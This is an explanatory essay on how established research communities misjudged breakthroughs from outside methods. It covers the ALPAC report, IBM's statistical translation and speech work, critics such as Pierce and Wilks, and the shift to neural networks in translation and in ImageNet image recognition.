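# How established research communities misjudged breakthroughs that came from outside their methods

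## What counts as a breakthrough that specialists misjudged?

Researchers often forecast when and how a hard problem in their field will be solved. Funding bodies, companies and governments use these forecasts to decide what to fund and what to prepare for, reasonably assuming that specialists know the problem best. But some specialists in machine translation, object recognition, the board game Go, protein structure, weather forecasting and mathematics expected slow progress, or progress by their own methods. Then a method from another field, in most cases artificial intelligence (AI), advanced faster than they had thought likely.

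Whether the specialists were wrong, and about what, depends on their exact words. For example, "no machine will do this within ten years" is a forecast about a date, while "our present methods will not do this" is a claim only about those methods.

### Fields, methods and outsiders

A research field gradually comes to own a problem as people study it full time, found journals and conferences for it, train students in it and agree on what a good answer looks like. Eventually, anyone who wants to know about the problem asks them. Klein, in *The Dialectic and Rhetoric of Disciplinary and Interdisciplinary*, defines a discipline in the usual way, as the specialised study of particular objects with particular methods, concepts and tools, and adds that its members test new ideas against shared ideals. Other fields can still study the problem. Two fields may study different aspects of one phenomenon,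 as the philosophers of science Darden and Maull point out in *Interfield Theories*, and a question that arises in one field may need help from another to answer. A physicist can study how a protein folds, but a journalist who wants a forecast on the subject will probably call a biologist.

A method is a repeatable way of getting answers, together with assumptions about which information matters. For example, the traditional method of weather forecasting starts from measurements of today's atmosphere and solves the equations of physics on a grid that covers the globe. Another method uses a computer to find which weather patterns tend to follow which in decades of past records. Both produce a map of tomorrow's temperatures. Using a faster computer to run the traditional method on a finer grid does not make it a new method. A narrow specialist is a researcher whose expertise lies in one problem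 or one family of methods.

An outside method is one that researchers developed mainly outside the field or subfield that was responsible for the problem. The label depends on where the method was developed, not on who applied it. If a meteorologist learns the record-based method from computer scientists and builds a forecasting system with it, an insider has imported an outside method. Joint teams are also common, as are methods that come only partly from outside. For example, a minority within a field may keep working on an approach that most of their colleagues have dropped, until it returns through a neighbouring subfield. These mixed cases still count, but if insiders imported the method, then some specialists saw its promise, and the pessimism of the others does not represent the opinion of the whole field.

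In most of the cases from AI, the outside method was a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, very loosely modeled on nerve cells. To build one that tells cats from dogs, engineers feed in correctly labeled photographs instead of writing rules about ears and tails. They compare the network's output with each label and adjust every connection slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. After a great many such corrections, the network can usually sort photographs it was not trained on. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers of units on large amounts of data. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text, first to predict the next word or piece of a word, and then often further by trial and reward.

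Researchers compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A benchmark measures a skill such as recognising objects with a score that anyone can follow from year to year, though the score covers only what is in the set. Surveys of researchers usually report the median forecast, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people expect some achievement in 2025, 2028, 2030, 2045 and 2100, the median is 2030, while the average is later than 2045 because the last answer pulls it up. The median alone doesn't show that the earliest and latest forecasts are 75 years apart. A single forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the chance of success is even.

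### Timing errors and route errors

A contemporaneous prediction is a dated statement about future progress, made before anyone knew the outcome. It contains a timing error if it puts an advance much too early or much too late. The 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, the meeting that gave AI its name, contains a famous error of the first kind. Its organisers, who knew as much about the subject as anyone, thought that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of a list of problems that included getting machines to use language and form concepts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) finds the proposal careful and plausible for its time, but badly wrong.

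In a route error, the forecaster predicts that the wrong method will succeed or rules out the one that does. Armstrong and colleagues similarly separate dated predictions, which they call "timelines", from "issues", which are claims about a problem with some or all approaches. An example of a timeline is the forecast that by 2000 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which it has to pass for a human in conversation. Their examples of issues include the undated claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

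The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made both a sound judgement and a route error in a combative 1965 paper on AI for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He predicted that optimism about AI would fade and that computers would have great trouble with the ambiguity of language. Armstrong and colleagues, who call him an intelligent outsider, judge that he was often right, and for the right reasons. But he also concluded that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that the long-term answer would have to involve "non-digital automata". Digital computers went on to beat the best human chess players. Dreyfus had seen the limits of existing methods but did not foresee that AI researchers would find others.

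Neither kind of error includes a plain refusal to take a method seriously. An editor who rejects a paper unread, or a department that will not hire anyone who works on a certain approach, may hold a subject back for years, but neither has made a prediction that later events could prove true or false. Historians can use such refusals as good evidence of a field's attitudes, but they need other sources for its predictions.

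Specialists can be right about a route and wrong about timing, because most problems have more than one possible solution and a technology fails only if every approach to it fails. The essay *Technology Forecasting* gives the example of flight. A critic of the Wright brothers, or of the Montgolfiers and their balloons, could have correctly said that their methods would never lead to the flight of birds, but would have been wrong to add that human flight was impossible or centuries away.

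Suppose a specialist correctly gives her own field's method a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem within ten years, and six approaches in other fields each have an independent 10 per cent chance. The chance that all seven fail is 0.95 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.50, so the problem is about as likely as not to be solved within the decade, even though her estimate for her own method was correct. Approaches that all wait for the same data or faster computers will tend to fail together, which would make a solution less likely. For some problems, a claim about one method does settle the matter. If the laws of physics forbid a result, no other approach will help, and *Technology Forecasting* also allows for technologies that have one very difficult step with no apparent way around it.

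### What a case has to contain

A breakthrough counts as one that specialists misjudged only if it meets five conditions. There must be a dated statement, and whoever made it must have been a recognised specialist in that problem at the time, which excludes journalists and eminent scientists from other fields. The statement must be specific enough to be wrong, and the outcome must be known. The origin of the winning method must also be traceable, so that readers can check that it came from outside.

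Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for forecasts over ten years or more that he could score, and found little he could learn from. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked, and it was somewhat too high. A 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988 can't be scored without first deciding what "reliable" means. Forecasters also seldom stated how confident they were, which makes their record hard to judge, because being right half the time is a good result at 50 per cent confidence but a bad one at 90.

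An expert's verbal forecast may not make clear what probability the expert has in mind. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and within four years he was in charge of the first one. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, an essay that examines a handful of such famous cases, notes that when someone asked Fermi what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent. If so, he may not have been wrong, since things with a one-in-ten chance do happen. A commenter on the essay objected that Fermi had still thought a chain reaction probably impossible, and that if experts say "remote" when they mean ten per cent, nobody can learn much by listening to them. The second point seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer numerical forecasts.

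Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy, perhaps the best-known misjudgement by a scientist, does poorly on the same test. He spoke in September 1933 to the British Association, a yearly gathering of scientists. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) ran a cable dated 11 September that reported him as saying experiments had proved the hope of energy from splitting the atom "to be moonshine". A few days later the journal *Nature*, in a passage reprinted by the physics blog Backreaction (2011), reported his warning to people who looked for power in atomic transmutations that such expectations were "the merest moonshine". The two accounts differ in wording, and neither contains a dated prediction. Rutherford was talking about reactions set off by the proton beam of a new accelerator, and Backreaction considers his remark perfectly reasonable in that context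 because such a beam is a hopelessly inefficient source of power. The method that worked was the chain reaction, which occurred to Leo Szilard soon after the speech, partly out of annoyance at it. Rutherford's words as printed were a poor guide to the outcome, but he was right about the method he was discussing, and the successful idea came from a fellow physicist.

Another favourite example rests on a recollection rather than a printed record. Wilbur Wright told an audience in 1908 that in 1901 he had said to his brother that "men would not fly for 50 years". As *Failures in technology forecasting?* points out, he may have invented the story, misremembered, or been recalling a moment of frustration that was never a real forecast. A recollection like this is weaker evidence than a printed statement because the speaker already knows how things turned out. People edit their memories without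 noticing, as Armstrong and colleagues warn. Many of the political experts studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they really had, according to *Expert Political judgment*, on Jason Collins's blog. Memory can also exaggerate past doubts, since an inventor has some reason to remember that everybody thought the thing impossible, which makes the achievement seem larger.

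For similar reasons, forecasters should not grade their own predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book in 1999 with many predictions for 2009. Assessments he commissioned found 102 of 108 correct in one count and 127 of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues gave the same book to nine volunteers, who rated 42 per cent of the statements true or weakly true.

Even a case that meets all five conditions doesn't show how often specialists err. People remember Go and protein structure because the results surprised them, but they rarely collect the forecasts of slow progress that came true. *Failures in technology forecasting?* argues that someone looking for four striking failures would find them almost as easily if experts were right 99 per cent of the time as if they were right 1 per cent.

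### Marking one statement

In an invented example, a researcher who has spent twenty years on handwriting recognition writes in a journal in 2010: "Computers will not read doctors' prescriptions as accurately as pharmacists in the next decade with current methods." The current methods in her field are rules that people write about the shapes of letters. In 2016, a group that had worked on photographs trains a neural network on millions of scanned prescriptions, and the network matches pharmacists' accuracy on a benchmark. The rule-based programs never come close to that accuracy.

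The statement has a date and a qualified author, and the outcome and the origin of the method are both clear. The remaining question is whether it was specific enough to be wrong. "As accurately as pharmacists" can be tested, and "in the next decade" means by 2020. "With current methods" is ambiguous, because neural networks existed in 2010 but hardly anyone in her field used them. If they count as current, she made a route error, since a method she had ruled out succeeded in six years. If she meant the methods of her own field, which is the natural reading, her statement was true.

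Her statement was true only of the rules. It would have been just as true if another method had succeeded in 2011 or in 2019, so the ten years in it put no limit on when a machine would read prescriptions. A hospital manager could not have learned from her whether to plan for such a machine. If she had left off the last three words, she would have made a timing error of at least four years. If she had written that only a detailed model of how the pen moves would ever do the job, she would have made a route error with no date. If she had only declined to review the other group's paper, she would have made no claim to judge.

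The manager needed to make a forecast such as "I put the chance that any method at all does this by 2020 at one in five." One such forecast would not show whether she was a good judge, but fifty would. To write even one, she would have had to ask what people in other fields were doing.

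## What did translation and speech researchers expect of statistical methods?

In the decade up to 1966, US government agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work, largely in the hope of using computers to translate Russian scientific papers into English. Three of them, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency, sought advice on whether to continue from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman was John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories who had supervised the team that invented the transistor. The committee published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966), usually called the ALPAC report.

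The committee counted as machine translation only a process that turned foreign text into useful English without help from a human translator or editor. Its members saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of that. They thought it very unlikely to arrive suddenly, though they could not rule that out. In one test, people who read raw machine output in physics were 21 per cent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. When Air Force staff corrected the output by hand, 1,000 Russian words cost $36, compared with $33 for a contract translator. Translators were not in short supply, since the US Employment Service had about 500 registered as looking for work and no requests for a full-time one.

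Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Pierce that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but that it was "anybody's guess" how soon the missing basic knowledge would come. He had written in 1964 that adequate translation needed a machine that could "understand" its text. The committee recommended that the government fund computational linguistics, including statistical work, as a science in its own right, and that it also fund practical aids for human translators. Pierce estimated that the science would cost $2.5 to $3 million a year.

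Funders paid more attention to the bad news. According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for some twenty years, and people began to keep quiet about their interest in the subject. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, thought the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower".

The committee's forecast of timing was good. In *Current Research in Machine Translation* (1990), Harold Somers, a translation researcher in Manchester, looked back over almost 25 years and conceded that results were not much better than those of the systems the committee had seen. His paper also weakens the suspicion that the forecast came true only because it cut off funding. European governments had paid for Eurotra, the biggest translation project, and even its members would have admitted that they had more problems left than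 solved.

The committee was worse at predicting where progress would come from. *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008), a post on the blog Earning My Turns, argues that the committee got the future of language processing "exactly wrong" because it expected progress to come from detailed linguistic theories. The method that succeeded came from communication theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines, which should have been natural to an engineer from Bell. The criticism is a little harsh, since the committee never wrote that statistics would fail and even listed it among the subjects worth supporting, though it plainly placed its hopes in the linguists.

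### Pierce's letter and the case against counting

Pierce was much blunter in 1969, in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* that no committee had to approve. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the engineer who did most to prove Pierce wrong, quotes the letter at length. Pierce compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He also made a serious technical argument. He pointed out that listeners don't catch every word, but know roughly what a conversation is about and guess the rest. He concluded that a general "phonetic typewriter", which would type whatever anyone said, was "simply impossible" unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English.

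Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research for some years, as Furui (2015) recounts in *Whither Speech Recognition?*. Most other American groups left the field or retreated to small problems, such as recognising single words drawn from a short list and spoken by one known speaker.

Pierce's letter was about engineering habits and the need for understanding, but the objection to statistics itself came from linguistics, above all from Noam Chomsky. In 1957 he compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. He argued that neither had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would treat them as equally remote, although only the first is grammatical. By 1969 he was calling the notion of the probability of a sentence "entirely useless", and Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, recalls that most experts in language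 processing and AI agreed. In the late 1970s Kenneth Church, a doctoral student at MIT, passed on to Liberman a saying of one of his professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake."

### How IBM's method worked

IBM started research on speech recognition in 1972 because its managers worried that computers would become fast enough for every existing purpose, and speech looked likely to need a great deal of computing. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, says he came from Cornell University for a summer job and took over the group. He was an information theorist, and only four of his colleagues knew anything about speech.

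The group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. The speaker had a string of words in mind, the mouth and the microphone turned it into sound, and the computer's job was to find the most probable original. From 1987 they applied the same idea to translation. They pretended that a French sentence was an English sentence that had come out garbled, and looked for the English sentence *E* that was most probable given the French sentence *F*. By the ordinary rules of probability, this is the *E* with the largest value of

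P(F | E) × P(E)

The translation model estimates P(F | E), the probability that an English sentence *E* would be translated as the French sentence *F*, and the language model estimates P(E), the probability of *E* occurring in English text. Bayes' rule also divides by P(F), but P(F) is the same for every candidate *E*, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest.

The translation model needs pairs of texts that say the same thing in two languages. Canada's parliament publishes its debates, called Hansard, in both English and French, and the group used about three million sentences of them. If "maison" often appears in the French versions of sentences that contain "house", the computer raises the probability that "house" is translated as "maison". Somers reports that "the" became "le" with a probability of 0.610 and "la" with a probability of 0.178.

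The language model needs only English text. IBM's version estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it. If a collection of text contains "the blue" 1,000 times and "the blue house" 30 times, the estimated probability of "house" after "the blue" is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3 per cent. Many good sequences never occur in the collection and would get a probability of zero, so the group blended in the frequencies of word pairs and single words. This blending also helps to answer Chomsky, because it lets a model give different probabilities to two sentences that nobody has written.

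Suppose the computer has to translate "la maison bleue", and that "house" produces "maison" with a probability of 0.5, "blue" produces "bleue" with 0.3, and "white" produces "bleue" with 0.0001. The 0.178 below is IBM's own figure, and the other numbers are invented. This example ignores changes of position and English words that produce two French words or none, which the real model had to allow for.

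| Candidate | Translation model | Language model (per 100 million) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the blue house | 0.178 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0267 | 40 | 1.07 |
| the house blue | 0.0267 | 1 | 0.027 |
| the white house | 0.178 × 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.0000089 | 900 | 0.008 |

The translation model scores "the blue house" and "the house blue" equally, but the language model gives the first a higher probability. The language model alone would rank "the white house" above both, because it is much more common in English, but the translation model gives that phrase a very low probability. Together, the two models select "the blue house" without a programmed rule that French adjectives usually follow their nouns.

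The language model also guesses from context, as Pierce said listeners do, though crudely. He was right that sound alone is not enough, but he overestimated how much knowledge the guessing required. Counts of three-word sequences worked surprisingly well. By 1984 the group had a system called Tangora that took dictation almost as fast as people spoke, from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, if the speaker had trained it and paused between words. It fell well short of Pierce's general typewriter, but it worked without anything like a native speaker's intelligence.

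Jelinek writes that even the inventors of the statistical approach were "sure" (the quotation marks are his) that a proper grammatical approach would do better than counting three-word sequences. In 1987 they paid the University of Lancaster to mark up English sentences with their grammar. But adding the parts of speech of earlier words to the language model did not help.

### The COLING review and the Pittsburgh panel

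The group sent its first translation results to COLING 1988, the main international conference on computational linguistics. Jelinek prints part of what he calls the "rejection review", dated 1 March 1988. The anonymous reviewer granted that Warren Weaver, a mathematician and a founder of machine translation, had suggested a statistical approach as early as 1949, but wrote that the approach "was universally recognized as mistaken by 1950". The reviewer added that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that the paper was outside the conference's subject.

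*A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988), which Jelinek co-wrote, appeared in the proceedings of that conference, although people often retell this as the story of a field that shut out statistical work. It is very probably the paper under review, since it came from the same group, went to the same conference and presented early results. Either the organisers overruled the reviewer or the group revised its submission. Jelinek, telling the story 21 years later, does not explain which. Within a month of the review, the group presented *A Statistical Approach to French/English Translation* (1988) at a conference at MIT that began on 21 March, and it presented a paper of the same title in Pittsburgh in June.

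The review is still good evidence of how one specialist thought. It contains no date and no forecast of performance, but the reviewer did rule out a method, and for a poor reason. Weaver's idea had failed to catch on when there were no large bilingual texts that a computer could read and hardly any computers, and the reviewer took that failure to show that the idea itself was bad.

A panel at the Pittsburgh conference discussed the question "Where will MT be in the next 20 years - honestly?" Somers, one of the panelists, expected the main developments to be investment in dictionaries and more convenient software for people who correct machine output. On the same panel, Peter Brown of IBM presented the statistical system. Two years later, Somers described the reaction as "hostile, to say the least" and admitted, "I joined the attack." The critics mainly wanted to know where the linguistics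 was.

By 1990 Somers had changed his mind. About 48 per cent of IBM's translations either matched the official version or kept its meaning, and he noted that few commercial systems did significantly better. He now thought the work deserved to be taken seriously, and that in 1988 he had missed its purpose, which was to test assumptions that everyone had accepted since 1966. Church and Hovy (1993), in *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation*, cite IBM's finding that repairing the system's output took 776 keystrokes, while typing the same translations from scratch took 1,916.

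His twenty years ended in 2008. That year, Earning My Turns described statistical translation as perhaps the fastest-moving area of language processing and reported that its core idea had spread through the field's main conference. Better dictionaries and editing software did arrive, but they were not the main development.

### Wilks and the ceiling

Yorick Wilks, of the University of Sheffield, was a more careful critic. He had spent his career on systems that represent meaning explicitly. In *Developments in MT Research in the US* (1993), which he reprinted with few changes as *Stone Soup and the French Room* (1994), he identified the bad arguments against IBM before giving his own. He conceded that IBM's statistical system had done better than many sceptics had believed it could. But it had not equalled SYSTRAN, a commercial system built from hand-written rules and dictionaries.

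His evidence came from tests that the US defence research agency supervised, on texts that neither side had used in development. IBM's system, Candide, did "significantly worse" than SYSTRAN, and its quality varied more from text to text. Figures that IBM published show Candide improving quickly, from a level well below that of human translators. On scales from 0 to 1, its score for fluency (how well the English read) rose from 0.511 in the July 1992 round to 0.580 in the July 1993 round, and its score for adequacy (how much of the original content came through) rose from 0.575 to 0.670. Human translators working without a machine scored about 0.83 for fluency and 0.84 for adequacy.

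Wilks thought the only real issue was whether pure statistics had a natural ceiling, and he suspected that it did. By his account, IBM's purely statistical system stalled at about 40 per cent of sentences acceptably translated, and IBM then added tables of word endings, distinctions between senses and other linguistic knowledge. He compared this to stone soup, the folk tale in which a traveller offers to make soup from a stone and the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. Another reason he gave for a ceiling was that the language model used only three words at a time, while in every language some words depend on others much further away. Lengthening the window was not practical, because a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences and 625 trillion four-word ones, and no collection of text could show how often each occurs.

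Wilks had found a real limit. He wrote that if a model could take account of 75,000 words at once, generating whole novels would be trivial, but he regarded such a model as out of reach. He also found it hard to imagine that "purely statistical methods" could summarise a text or answer questions, which large language models now do routinely. To his credit, he warned that with enough text any feature of language would leave statistical traces, though he doubted that anyone could ever collect and use that much.

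### Neural networks replace the counts

By 2009 the statistical researchers, once outsiders, had become the establishment. "The statistical approach is clearly dominant," Jelinek told the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society, when it gave him a lifetime award. He added that speech recognition and translation were both still very far from solved, and that new students need not fear having to change fields mid-career.

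Kenneth Church had worked with statistical methods for two decades when he suggested, in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011), that the field swings between learning from data and reasoning from principles every twenty years or so. For the 2010s he tentatively predicted "A Return to Rationalism?". He argued that his generation had solved the easier problems and that the next would have to take more seriously Chomsky's point about dependencies between words far apart in a sentence. He also admitted that those who revived statistical methods had never imagined how successful they would be.

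The next generation of systems did deal with distant words, but by learning even more from data. The change started in speech. Statistical recognisers still used IBM's two-part formula, and the part that matched sounds to words usually described each sound with a mixture of bell curves. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, replaced these mixtures with a many-layered neural network in a small test. Speech researchers at Microsoft adopted the method, and Seide, Li and Yu (2011) reported in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* that it cut the share of wrong words on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. In 2012 researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint paper supporting it.

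Speech researchers did as much as outsiders to bring deep neural networks into their field. They had tried smaller networks around 1990, and most had gone back to models based on bell curves. The later networks had more layers, and researchers had more data and faster computers to train them. By October 2016 a Microsoft team's system matched professional transcribers on the benchmark of telephone conversations, getting roughly 6 per cent of words wrong.

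In translation, a single neural network replaced the whole formula. It reads the French sentence, turns it into lists of numbers, and then produces the English one word at a time, taking account of every word it has already written. It stores no table of sequences. Training gives words with similar uses similar numbers, so the network can assign a sensible probability to a sequence it has never seen, which removes the obstacle Wilks had described. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) reported a score of 34.8 from English to French on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100. An established statistical system scored 33.3. The gap was small, but the statistical system had been refined for many years.

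In *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015), Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor and that year's president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, compared the arrival of deep learning at the field's conferences to a tsunami. He observed that work on language had not yet seen the sudden error reductions of 25 or 50 per cent that speech and vision had. He thought this could easily remain the case, because such gains might be possible only where the input is a raw signal such as sound or an image. Manning was not sceptical of deep learning, and his own group was building neural translation systems. He thought linguists should worry less about deep learning and keep studying language.

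The large reduction in errors came within a year. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu and colleagues (2016) had people compare the new system with Google's existing statistical service on simple, isolated sentences. The new system made 60 per cent fewer errors on average across several language pairs. In 2018 another Google network, BERT, set new records on eleven language tasks after one long training run on plain text. Manning had written only that the gains might stay modest. Because he gave no probability, his remark, like Fermi's "remote possibility", can't count as a clear error, although anyone who planned for modest gains would have planned badly.

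| Date | Speaker | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | ALPAC | No useful unedited machine translation in immediate prospect | Right on timing for general text; progress later came from statistics more than from linguistic theory |
| 1969 | John Pierce | A general speech typewriter is impossible without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge | Route error: statistical and then neural systems did it with much less |
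| 1988 | Anonymous COLING reviewer | None dated; the statistical approach to translation is a known mistake | Route error: the approach was dominant by 2009 |
| 1988 | Somers | Over 20 years, mainly better dictionaries and editing software | Route error, which he largely conceded in 1990 |
| 1993 | Wilks | Pure statistics probably has a ceiling; summarising and question answering by it are hard to imagine | Right about three-word models, wrong about learning from text in general |
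| 2009 | Jelinek | Speech and translation very far from solved; a whole career's work remains | Too slow for speech: a system matched transcribers on one benchmark in 2016 |
| 2011 | Church | Perhaps a return to rationalism in the 2010s | Route error: the field moved further towards learning from data |
| 2015 | Christopher Manning | Gains from deep learning in language might stay modest | Too vague to score; 60 per cent fewer translation errors in one 2016 comparison |

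## What did computer vision and Go researchers expect of neural networks?

Deep neural networks entered speech recognition partly through people who already worked on speech. They met more resistance in computer vision, the field that tries to get computers to recognise what is in a picture, until a contest in October 2012 changed most researchers' minds within about two years. In May 2014, the programmer behind one of the strongest programs for the board game Go guessed that a machine might need ten more years to beat a professional on equal terms, but one did so seventeen months later.

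### Features designed by hand

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of dots called pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. If a cat moves a little to the left, or a cloud dims the light, nearly every number changes although the cat is the same. Vision researchers therefore wrote programs that converted the pixels into features, which are measurements that change little with position and lighting. A very popular one was SIFT, which David Lowe of the University of British Columbia developed around 2000. It divides a 16-by-16-pixel square of the picture into 16 cells. In each cell it adds up how sharply the brightness changes in each of eight directions. The 16 × 8 = 128 totals describe the edges in that square, and they hardly change if the whole scene gets brighter.

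A photograph yields thousands of these lists, so another program had to summarise them. In the simplest version, it sorted the lists from the training pictures into perhaps 1,000 groups of similar ones, and then counted how many squares of a new picture fell into each group. The last part, the classifier, was the only one that learned from labelled examples. It worked out

y = sign(W₁F₁ + W₂F₂ + … + b)

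where each F is a count, each W is a weight set by training, and b is a constant. A positive total meant "cat" and a negative one "not a cat". Suppose that F₁ counts squares that look like whiskers, with a weight of 2, that F₂ counts squares that look like wheel rims, with a weight of −3, and that b is −4. A picture with five whisker squares and one wheel square gets 10 − 3 − 4 = 3, so the program calls it a cat.

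Yann LeCun of New York University, the best-known advocate of another approach, drew this design in his lecture slides. LeCun (2013) dated its dominance in object recognition to 2006–2012 and compared it to the speech recognisers of the 1990s and 2000s, in which engineers had also fixed the basic measurements of sound in advance. He objected that good features took experts a lot of work to design.

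### Features learned from examples

A convolutional network learns the features as well as the weights. Its first layer consists of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. If a filter has the weights −1, 0 and 1, and a row of pixels has the brightness values 10, 10, 10, 80 and 80, the sum at the first position is −10 + 0 + 10 = 0, and at the next two it is −10 + 0 + 80 = 70. The sum is large where dark meets light and zero where the brightness is even. The second layer slides its own filters over the results of the first, so it can detect combinations of edges, such as corners, and later layers can detect combinations of those. Between some layers, the network keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so a slight shift in the cat's position makes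 little difference.

The weights start as random numbers. For each training picture, the computer calculates how much the network's error *E* would change if each weight *w* changed slightly. This procedure is called backpropagation. The computer then makes a small correction to every weight:

new w = w − η × (∂E/∂w)

Here ∂E/∂w is the slope of the error for that weight, and η sets the size of the step. If the slope is 0.2 and η is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.002. Training adjusts every filter in every layer at the same time, which LeCun (2009) called "end-to-end learning".

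A convolutional network uses the same filter weights at every position in an image, so it needs far fewer weights than a network that connects every input to every output. The first layer of the network that won in 2012 had 96 filters, each 11 pixels square and three colours deep, for a total of about 35,000 weights. Connecting each of the layer's 150,528 inputs to each of its 290,400 outputs would have required about 44 billion.

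### What vision researchers thought before October 2012

Vision researchers left few dated forecasts about neural networks. The most direct record of their attitude comes from reviews of a paper that LeCun and his colleagues sent to the leading computer vision conference for its 2012 meeting. According to the prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the conference rejected LeCun's paper on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The prologue is by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

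According to LeCun's letter to the organisers, which circulated widely in 2012, he withdrew the paper himself after reading the reviews, which he considered too poor to answer politely. He protested that the paper beat the published results on standard image collections, and that reviewers had faulted the system for learning all its features.

The reported objection concerns the purpose of vision research, so a reviewer could have made it while expecting neural networks to outperform other methods. It resembles the 1988 complaint by an anonymous reviewer of IBM's work that the crude force of computers was not science. Neither reviewer predicted a date or a score.

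Krizhevsky and his co-authors also write that most vision researchers assumed a neural network would never learn to classify objects in natural images just from labelled examples. They wrote this five years after they had won, but Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed much of it the same year. He recalled that the mainstream did not believe neural networks could compete with hand-designed features, and admitted that he had been one of the sceptics. He repeated an old joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances even at the machine learning conference Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS). He had told Hinton that only results on the real-world pictures vision researchers used would convince them.

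Malik's condition was fair, given the evidence at the time. Neural networks held records mainly on small problems such as handwritten digits, which many vision researchers regarded as toys. In *Deep Learning*, his slides for a May 2008 workshop on recognition, LeCun (2008) argued that nobody could build the second layer of features by hand, but he conceded that the shallow, hand-designed architecture was the only one that could work with 30 training examples per category. Until about 2009, labelled collections generally held tens of thousands of images, and the sceptics were right about collections of that size.

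They mistakenly treated this as a fact about neural networks in general, as the 1988 reviewer had done with statistical translation. Some neural network researchers made the same mistake. Krizhevsky and his co-authors recall that after the 1980s many researchers concluded that training deep networks from random starting weights was too difficult, when the networks had mainly lacked labelled data and computing power.

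Fei-Fei Li's computer vision group released ImageNet in 2009, and the collection grew to some 15 million labelled pictures in 22,000 categories. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, it attracted little notice for its first couple of years. From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly contest on about 1.2 million of the pictures in 1,000 categories. Each picture had one official label, but a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, so a program could make five guesses and scored an error only if none matched.

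### The 2012 contest and what followed

The Toronto network had about 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers and took five or six days to train on two graphics chips made for video games. The team enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. They also switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each training step, which prevented the network from memorising the examples.

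In the official ImageNet results, the Toronto team's neural network had an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features, had 26.2 per cent. The Toronto team had trained part of its winning entry on extra ImageNet pictures, but its entry that used only the supplied data had an error rate of 16.4 per cent. A later analysis by ImageNet (2013) found that the network did better than the runner-up in nearly all categories.

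The entries below second place are also informative. Oxford had 27.0 per cent and a joint French team 27.1, so three strong groups using hand-designed features finished within a point of one another, and none did better than the 25.8 per cent that had won in 2011. The contest's history, told in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), shows the change of method:

| Year | Winner | Error (%) | Method |
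|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and US universities | 28.2 | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8 | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 15.3 (16.4 on supplied data) | Convolutional network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 | Several convolutional networks |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7 | Deeper convolutional network |

*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011, and that only the Toronto team did in 2012. In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined. The vast majority of them used convolutional networks, and by 2014 almost all teams did.

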